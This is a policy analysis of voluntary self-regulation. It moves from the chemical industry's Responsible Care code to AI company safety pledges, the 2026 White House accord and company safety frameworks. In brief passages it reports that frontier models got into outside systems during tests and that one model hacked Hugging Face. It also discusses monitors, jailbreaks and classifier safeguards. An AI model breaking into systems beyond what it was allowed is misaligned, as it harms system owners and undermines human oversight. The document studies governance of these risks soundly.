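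The method can still go wrong if pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana in some other way. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the code would look worse than it was. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and copied it in Louisiana, the code would look better than it was. The estimated increase also grew between the two versions, so its size is uncertain, but neither version shows the reduction that members had promised.

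The results for accidents are much better. Using data from 2,963 plants over the same years, the same two economists estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, while a steady release of chemicals costs the company little. Companies had created Responsible Care to protect their reputation after accidents damaged it. If this is right, a voluntary code is more likely to prevent harms that are sudden and expensive for the company than harms that build up slowly and fall on other people.

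### Outside certification

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify its members. The requirement began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Certification seems to address the main weakness of the original code, which was that companies assessed their own compliance.

However, it made little measurable difference. The published version of Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's study (2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credits his research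 with helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise, which looks optimistic given these two studies.

Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they didn't set a limit on emissions. A plant with an excellent system could pass even if it polluted heavily, which may explain the result.

Certification of this kind sometimes works. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which facilities certified to that standard cut pollution more than others. But facilities generally choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, while Responsible Care required audits of every member, including those that had joined mainly for the reputation. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues also found signs of an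 improvement in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have taken several years to work. The recession of 2007 to 2009 is another possible explanation, because it may have cut production more at some plants than at others.

### Doing enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why an industry might cut pollution before any law requires it. People who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, which takes time and money. Firms can therefore prevent a law by cleaning up just enough that its further benefit wouldn't be worth the campaign.

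In a simplified version of the argument, L is the value to the public of the cuts that a law would require, V is the value of the cuts that firms make voluntarily, and F is the cost of a successful campaign. The public campaigns for the law if

L − V > F

Firms can prevent the law at the lowest cost by making voluntary cuts worth V = L − F to the public, where L is the law's value to the public and F is the cost of campaigning for it. If the law would be worth $100 million and a campaign would cost $30 million, firms need to make voluntary cuts worth $70 million. The public is no worse off than if it had paid for the campaign and won, and the firms avoid the most expensive cuts.

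If the campaign would cost $120 million, nobody will start one, so the firms don't need to make voluntary cuts. Firms can also lobby to make a campaign more expensive. If their lobbying raises its cost from $30 million to $60 million, voluntary cuts worth $40 million are enough to prevent it.

The public can also lose because it doesn't know what firms are doing. If people believe the voluntary cuts are worth $70 million when they are worth only $20 million, they will give up a campaign that would have left them $50 million better off. A similar problem arises when the people harmed cannot campaign themselves, for example because they live in another country.

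Maxwell and colleagues found that firms reduced toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. They used membership in conservation groups to measure that threat. The finding supports the theory, although more members may also mean that more customers and employees care about pollution.

An industry's members have different interests, though the theory treats them almost as a single company. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry. Each firm would therefore prefer its competitors to do the expensive work. Large companies with well-known names have the most to lose from a bad reputation, and King and Lenox found that they were more likely to join Responsible Care, but the code gave them no way to punish members that did nothing.

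The code also did not prevent regulation for long. Government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. The code may have delayed some of those rules or given regulators a model to copy.

### Policies that pass for compliance

Firms that can influence what counts as obeying a law may not need to prevent it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea by studying American laws against discrimination at work. These laws don't say exactly what an employer must do, so employers created anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue that such structures first became signs of compliance inside companies and later influenced how judges understood the law. A court may then treat a grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether employees who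 use it get a fair hearing.

Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations subject to the law help to determine its meaning. This can happen without dishonesty, since a personnel manager may sincerely believe that the new procedure works. A judge can also examine a written policy far more easily than the culture of an office.

Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) develops the theory at length. Nearly all American companies now have anti-discrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. That gap alone doesn't prove that the policies are empty, since education and other factors also affect who gets these jobs. In a review of the book, law professor Kimberly Krawiec identified three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for firms.

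Responsible Care may have influenced regulators in a similar way. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are the only type that a facility's current performance doesn't trigger. Inspectors may have accepted membership as a sign of safety, as Edelman's theory would suggest. But if members did have fewer accidents, inspecting other companies more made sense.

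*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

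The last finding is discouraging for a code like Responsible Care, which attracted firms that polluted more than their peers. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a firm's existing willingness to behave well but can't replace enforcement. King and Lenox emphasize punishment more and suggest that a code may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". Both pairs of researchers agree that people outside a company must be able to see what it does.

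### What carries over to AI

AI companies also share a reputation, and a disaster at one could bring regulation on all of them. Like the chemical codes, their voluntary commitments often specify a process, such as testing a model before release, without defining an acceptable result. Krawiec's three conditions also apply to AI, where the law is new, safety has no agreed measure, and lawyers and consultants advise companies on what to do. Responsible Care suggests that auditing an AI company's procedures may achieve little if the auditor never checks whether the models are safe.

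The effect of voluntary codes is harder to study in AI than in the chemical industry. A pound of arsenic is the same at every plant, but a model's score on a safety test depends on the questions and on how hard the testers try to make it misbehave. A developer's newest model may be more dangerous than its last because it is more capable, even if the developer has become more careful. AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, and King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs would be "almost impossible".

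The small number of frontier AI developers would also make a voluntary code's effect hard to measure. Even with about 1,500 chemical firms to study, economists got different answers depending on how they accounted for firms choosing whether to join. A small group may find it easier to cooperate, as the nuclear industry did. But regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, and a government regulator backed their safety body. AI developers compete intensely, so one that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to another that doesn't.

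Governments could still require AI developers to report things that are easier to count, such as security breaches, serious accidents and the tests completed before each release. A register of these reports would be most useful if it began before the next voluntary code and included companies that refused to sign the code.

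## Company pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight safety commitments to the White House. In September 2026 six companies, four of them from the original seven, made a second, much shorter set. Neither set includes a penalty for breaking the commitments. Researchers have scored companies on the 2023 commitments, and the weaknesses they found are a good guide to what to look for in the 2026 set.

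### The eight commitments of 2023

The White House set out the commitments in three pages. Companies promised to have staff and outside experts red-team their models. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computer systems, control physical equipment, or copy itself. They would also look for social harms such as discrimination. Companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments.

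Two more commitments dealt with security. Companies would protect the weights of unreleased models by storing them securely, limiting access to staff who needed it, and watching for insiders who might steal them. They would also run "bug bounty" schemes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

The White House presented the last four commitments as ways to earn public trust. Companies would mark AI-made audio and images so that people could recognise them, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study social risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

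Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its AI features, Apple Intelligence.

The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 could have signed it and taken on few obligations. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than its developer's previous best.

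The White House said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but it created no way to monitor their progress. Apart from the promised reports on models, companies didn't have to tell the public what they had done to meet their commitments. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

### How researchers turned promises into scores

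Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each quoting the text. They then searched each company's own blog posts, research papers, policies and model documentation up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to find documents they had missed, and checked those documents themselves.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, although two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. They attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments, which may also leave companies unsure whether they have kept them.

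The seventh commitment illustrates how the scoring worked. In it, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and manage AI's risks so that people could enjoy its benefits. Wang and colleagues turned each of the first four promises into a question but did not write a separate one for the fifth.

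To pass the question on trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Google also passed the other three questions, so it scored 100% on the commitment, while Inflection scored 50%. Amazon scored 75%, but the question it failed matters most to whether safety staff can delay a bad launch.

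What counts as protecting children is even harder to define. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse, although they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. A "yes" therefore means that a company did something relevant, which may be far too little.

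On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The averages varied much more between commitments than the overall figure suggests:

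| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research social risks | 4 | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Wang and colleagues give the average company score for protecting model weights as 17% in their summary, with 11 companies at zero, but as 23% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the lower average and full marks in the higher one. With either figure, companies scored worse on protecting weights than on any other commitment.

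Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for all the risks the White House listed. They were also the only two companies that earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The overall score also depends on how many questions there are about each commitment. Publishing reports accounts for seven of the 30 points and protecting model weights for three, so a company that did nothing to protect its weights would lose only 10% of the total. If each commitment counts equally, the average across companies falls from 53% to 49%. Some companies got four points for marking audio and images even though they didn't make any, which equals Apple's total score.

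### What the scores leave out

The scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight commitments, on public reports, was a promise to publish anything. On the other seven, companies lost points for not publishing evidence, which they had never promised to do.

Secrecy about security, though sometimes sensible, doesn't explain all the zero scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each publicly described some of their protections, and Wang and colleagues infer that other companies could disclose more without putting their model weights at risk.

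Companies' own claims about their progress can also mislead. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting instead. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty scheme without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better with a web page that lists each of its commitments and what it has done to meet them. Outsiders can check the specific claims on such a page, though the page itself doesn't prove that the company kept its word.

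A more serious problem in judging what the pledge achieved is that Wang and colleagues didn't score companies as they were before July 2023. Their automated search asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so some of the points may be for work that companies finished months before they signed. If OpenAI would already have earned 20 of its 25 points in June 2023, the pledge could account for five at most.

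One commitment was to add AI systems to companies' "existing bug bounty programs", so at least some of what it required was already in place. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have measured the pledge's effect. Nobody asked companies in 2023 to report what they changed because of a commitment, but Wang and colleagues recommend that they do.

A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven companies what they had done, for an article in MIT Technology Review. All but Inflection replied. She found signs of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing and reporting. Her findings agree fairly well with the later scores, but they also rely on what the companies said about themselves.

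### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The text has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

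The companies had reason to want a public gesture. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed that their models got into outside systems during tests. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the clearest account of the four things that each company should have:

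1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. These should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
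3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the auditors and from the staff who run the controls, and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described this kind of arrangement as "grading each other's homework".

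The other signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Both had signed in 2023, and xAI had not.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with those who misuse AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to pursue a company for deceiving its customers. The accord's last paragraph says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time", but Trump opposes federal legislation.

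Meta, one of the companies that the 2026 pledge covers, seems to have written the text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, cites an unnamed source who said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the pledge at a state dinner the week before. According to the reports that Stan summarises, Zuckerberg pitched the idea at the dinner, held for the Chinese president, and then drafted the pledge. If so, it went from idea to signed document in about a week. Few binding rules could be made that quickly, but the speed left almost no time for anyone else to object to the wording.

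The 2026 accord also has the baseline problem of the 2023 pledges. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. The accord can't have caused the halt, but someone comparing OpenAI's conduct in August and October might think it did.

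### The December deadlines

The accord itself contained no dates. On the day of the signing Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people to watch over AI safety. By December the job had gone to a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force met the six companies, and on 3 December the White House published a list of deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

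| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that checks whether the company is complying |

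The dates are an improvement on the 2023 pledges, which had no deadlines, so nobody could say that a company was late. But the promises are still voluntary, and LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knew what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

The timetable also leaves the board committees with little to review at first. They should meet by 31 January, but the standards are not due until that day, and auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had tested any of its controls.

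Several of the same companies also signed the Dumfries House Principles that week. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The principles are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had hosted the first talks two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that runs conferences, drafted the ten principles. Companies agree, for example, to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are broader than the American accord, so it would be even harder to show that a company had broken one.

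### Does the 2026 accord fix the faults of 2023?

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments at the end of their study. A commitment should state precisely its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. It should suit the companies that sign it. The public should also be able to verify it, for example through a report that each company publishes six months after signing. Clayton's task force and the six companies could have used these recommendations as a checklist.

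An outsider could easily check three of the accord's four points by asking whether the company has an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. The fourth point, on internal controls, matters most for safety, but its wording is as loose as anything in the 2023 pledges. The controls should be "robust" and work as intended, but each company decides what it intends. A developer that intended only to record dangerous requests could pass if the record was complete, even if its model answered every one of them.

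The December list has the same weakness, because "minimum internal standards" could mean either demanding tests or just a statement of intentions. Auditors could end up approving a management system without checking what it achieves, as under the chemical industry's Responsible Care code.

The 2026 accord is better targeted than the 2023 pledges. In 2023 the White House obtained nearly identical promises from companies in very different businesses, including some that mostly don't develop models but still promised to protect model weights. The 2026 text is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, and its four points make sense for such companies. Nvidia is the exception, because it matters mainly as a maker of AI chips, and the accord contains nothing specific to chips.

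But the accord, though well targeted, is of limited use because Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it. Microsoft is developing its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It scored 73% on the 2023 commitments and Amazon scored 67%, so neither has a record of ignoring voluntary promises. Their absence could help researchers judge the accord's effect. If the two companies hire outside safety auditors in 2027 at the same rate as the six signatories, it would be hard to credit the accord for the signatories' hiring. However, two companies are a very small comparison group, and they may copy the signatories to satisfy customers.

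The accord fails most clearly on public verification. Zuckerberg told reporters that auditors would check each company's procedures and report to its board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. None of the four points commits the companies to publishing those reports. Of the five items on the December list, companies must announce only the roadmap. In this respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, which at least included public reports on each model's abilities and limits.

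Still, the auditors are new. Under the 2023 text, outside experts would attack a company's models, but no outsider would check whether the company's safeguards worked or whether it had fixed known problems. An auditor with good access could learn things that Wang and colleagues could not have found in public documents. The board would then know more, but the public would know more only if the board or the auditor decided to tell it.

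### Supporters and critics

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has supported the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, although he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord aims to balance regulation with room for innovation, including new ways of making models safe.

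Narayanan's argument is strongest where nobody yet knows what works. A law passed in September 2026 might have required a particular method of keeping a model inside its test environment, just as companies were learning how their existing methods had failed. Under the accord, they can change their methods as soon as they find a better one. It also helps that boards and auditors are familiar institutions, which Congress could later make compulsory without having to create new ones.

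A promise can also influence companies without a legal penalty. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP, in a report carried by New Vision, that companies can't simply ignore such codes, particularly when calls for regulation are growing. A signatory that had hired no auditor by January would embarrass itself and the president, and would give Congress a good argument for a law. But Barbry doubted that self-regulation would solve the problem. He asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, and said an audit would not stop a model from hacking.

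If the accord persuades the public that companies are managing the problem, pressure for a law may fade, and companies would then lose their main reason to keep their promises. Economic models of self-regulation predict this, but it is too early to tell whether it is happening with the accord.

Critics who favour legal liability think the accord does not change developers' incentives. Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that reducing AI's harms to Americans requires strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. He argued that developers now make unsafe decisions and the American people bear the consequences. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, for instance, the hospital and its patients suffer much of the damage. A developer that had to pay for that damage would have a financial reason to prevent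 it, whether or not it had signed a pledge.

Liability has its own difficulties. Duball notes that without concrete rules it is hard to say whether the company that built a model or the one that used it should pay. Courts also act after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company has. Still, the legal threat is real. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit because its AI hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The accord might matter in such cases if a plaintiff cited a signed promise as evidence of what a careful developer ought to do.

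A narrower criticism comes from the audit business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore keep the promise by letting an auditor read its policies for a week, and another by giving a team of experts three months to try to get dangerous behaviour past its monitors. An auditor could also judge controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its report.

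Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from rules that required them. Her description of the gap is accurate, and easy to check because the accord is only a few hundred words long. Her remedies deserve more caution. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties, outside review of assessors' work, and reports that state what they left out. Disclosure would be useful no matter who did the auditing. Formal qualifications might keep out bad auditors, but they could also favour established audit firms over small groups of researchers who know more about how models misbehave.

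She also warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford the process. Even a perfect rule on independence would leave the developer choosing and paying its auditor. An auditor who finds a serious flaw just before a release may have to tell a paying client to delay. Because the reports go to the board, outsiders may never learn whether the auditor did so or whether the client listened.

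## Company safety frameworks, from the Seoul commitments to state law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen months later, California required the largest developers by law to publish a framework and follow it. Frameworks can therefore be used to compare what companies do under a promise with what they do under a law.

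### What companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's full-text copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists eight commitments. Companies would assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below them, and say what they would do if a model reached one. If they couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or release the model. Each company would publish a framework covering these steps before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

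The promise to stop went well beyond the White House pledges of 2023, but it had large gaps. Each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments only "as appropriate". It could withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, and it could later change its approach if it explained why. A note at the end said that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the text assigned no outsider to check and contained no penalties.

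Shared risk thresholds might have filled one of these gaps. According to the UK government, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop them, but companies were still writing their own in 2026.

### How a framework works

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, as it notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments: if a model could do a certain dangerous thing, Anthropic would add certain safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, the process in 2025 worked roughly like this:

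1. **Threshold.** The danger point is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
2. **Test.** Anthropic carried out a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute (a measure of training that also counts better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a finished model. Staff had to make the case that the model was still far enough from the threshold.
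3. **Safeguards.** If they couldn't make that case, Anthropic had to apply a stricter standard called ASL-3. Its plans had four layers: limits on who gets access, classifiers that check requests and answers as they appear, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a quick response to newly discovered "jailbreaks", which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic would also make the model's weights harder to steal.
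4. **Pause.** If the safeguards weren't ready in time, development and release had to wait.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says that when its models came close to a threshold, it often couldn't tell whether they had passed it, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. The company also says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy, and that some other companies then built similar classifiers related to biological weapons.

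This is some of the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does, because it involves a specific safeguard that users and researchers can try to break. But the evidence comes from the company itself, and Anthropic had made the promise eight months before Seoul, so the change can't be credited to the government pledge.

### Who kept the promise to publish

Anthropic was not the only company with an early policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the 16 signatories already had detailed policies. OpenAI (2025) reported on its Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit and pointed to a framework from December 2023.

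Four more companies signed the commitments after Seoul, bringing the total to 20. Twelve of the 20 have published a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). More than half of those twelve frameworks came out in 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025), which means many companies published close to the deadline or after it.

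| What they published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the two narrower documents. IBM's summarises how the company already governed AI but includes no plan for severe risks, and Samsung's covers AI that runs on devices.

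xAI's record is the oddest. It first published a draft with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds.

The Seoul pledge can therefore explain at most nine of the twelve frameworks. It may explain fewer, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic without a summit deadline, and others might have done the same. But nine companies published similar documents, most of them in the year of the deadline, which would be quite a coincidence if the pledge had no effect. It probably led many of them to write a framework sooner.

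Companies that ignored the deadline faced only minor consequences, mainly a bad grade from a non-profit. In July 2026, 17 months after the Paris summit, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published frameworks.

### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, where 0% meant that the framework didn't mention the practice and 100% that it described the practice as well as possible. Two researchers made the initial scores and two others reviewed them. The criteria fall into four areas with equal weight: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Anthropic's overall score, for example, is

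(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

That was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied its rivals' best provision on each criterion would get 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of ideas.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation has had decades to learn from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as an aspiration. Their findings about where the frameworks are vague are more useful. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta would stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that "uniquely" enables a catastrophe, so the commitment might not cover a model that is no more dangerous than a rival's. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

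These scores, like those for the White House pledges, measure documents. Ten of the twelve companies got at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but a company can follow a clear procedure and still approve a dangerous model. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

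For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of them about safety frameworks. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. The table compares the framework grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and with the SaferAI scores. It includes the five companies that have published a framework and are covered by all three assessments.

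| | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The assessments agree about the top and bottom of the rankings but disagree about Google DeepMind, which Stelling and colleagues marked down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute can give some credit even to a company with no framework. Alibaba, for example, got a D− in July, largely because of Chinese regulation.

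Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that its panel shares those concerns. Mistral, which got an F, replied that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

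### When the promises became harder to keep

Anthropic has published at least nine versions of its policy, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Many of the changes made the policy easier to comply with.

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short during the policy's first year. Its latest tests were three days late. It had replaced some of the specified test tasks without changing the policy. It had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to include the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic promised to keep better track of the missing techniques. For the other three, it revised the policy, doubling the interval between tests to six months, clarifying the wording on test tasks, and dropping the fixed margin.

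Anthropic made these changes because it found that a three-month schedule led its teams to test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable margin. Few companies publish a list of their own failures, and it would be a pity if criticism discouraged them from doing so. Still, a company that changes a target after missing it will appear to comply whether or not it becomes safer.

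A small revision by Anthropic in May 2025 raised a similar question. The company removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee bent on stealing a model, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It said that a few such employees add little to the risk of biological weapons, because people are more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than from a stolen model. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before activating ASL-3 that same month.

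The biggest change came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with two lists, one of what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the second list unilaterally.

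Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do research on the best models. It also said that its tests had given ambiguous results, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to implement some future safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

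The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

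Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic is worried about. The second promise would also be hard to trigger because the other frameworks disclose too little to provide strong evidence about any company. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it always had that freedom. The original promise was meant to limit its freedom not to pause.

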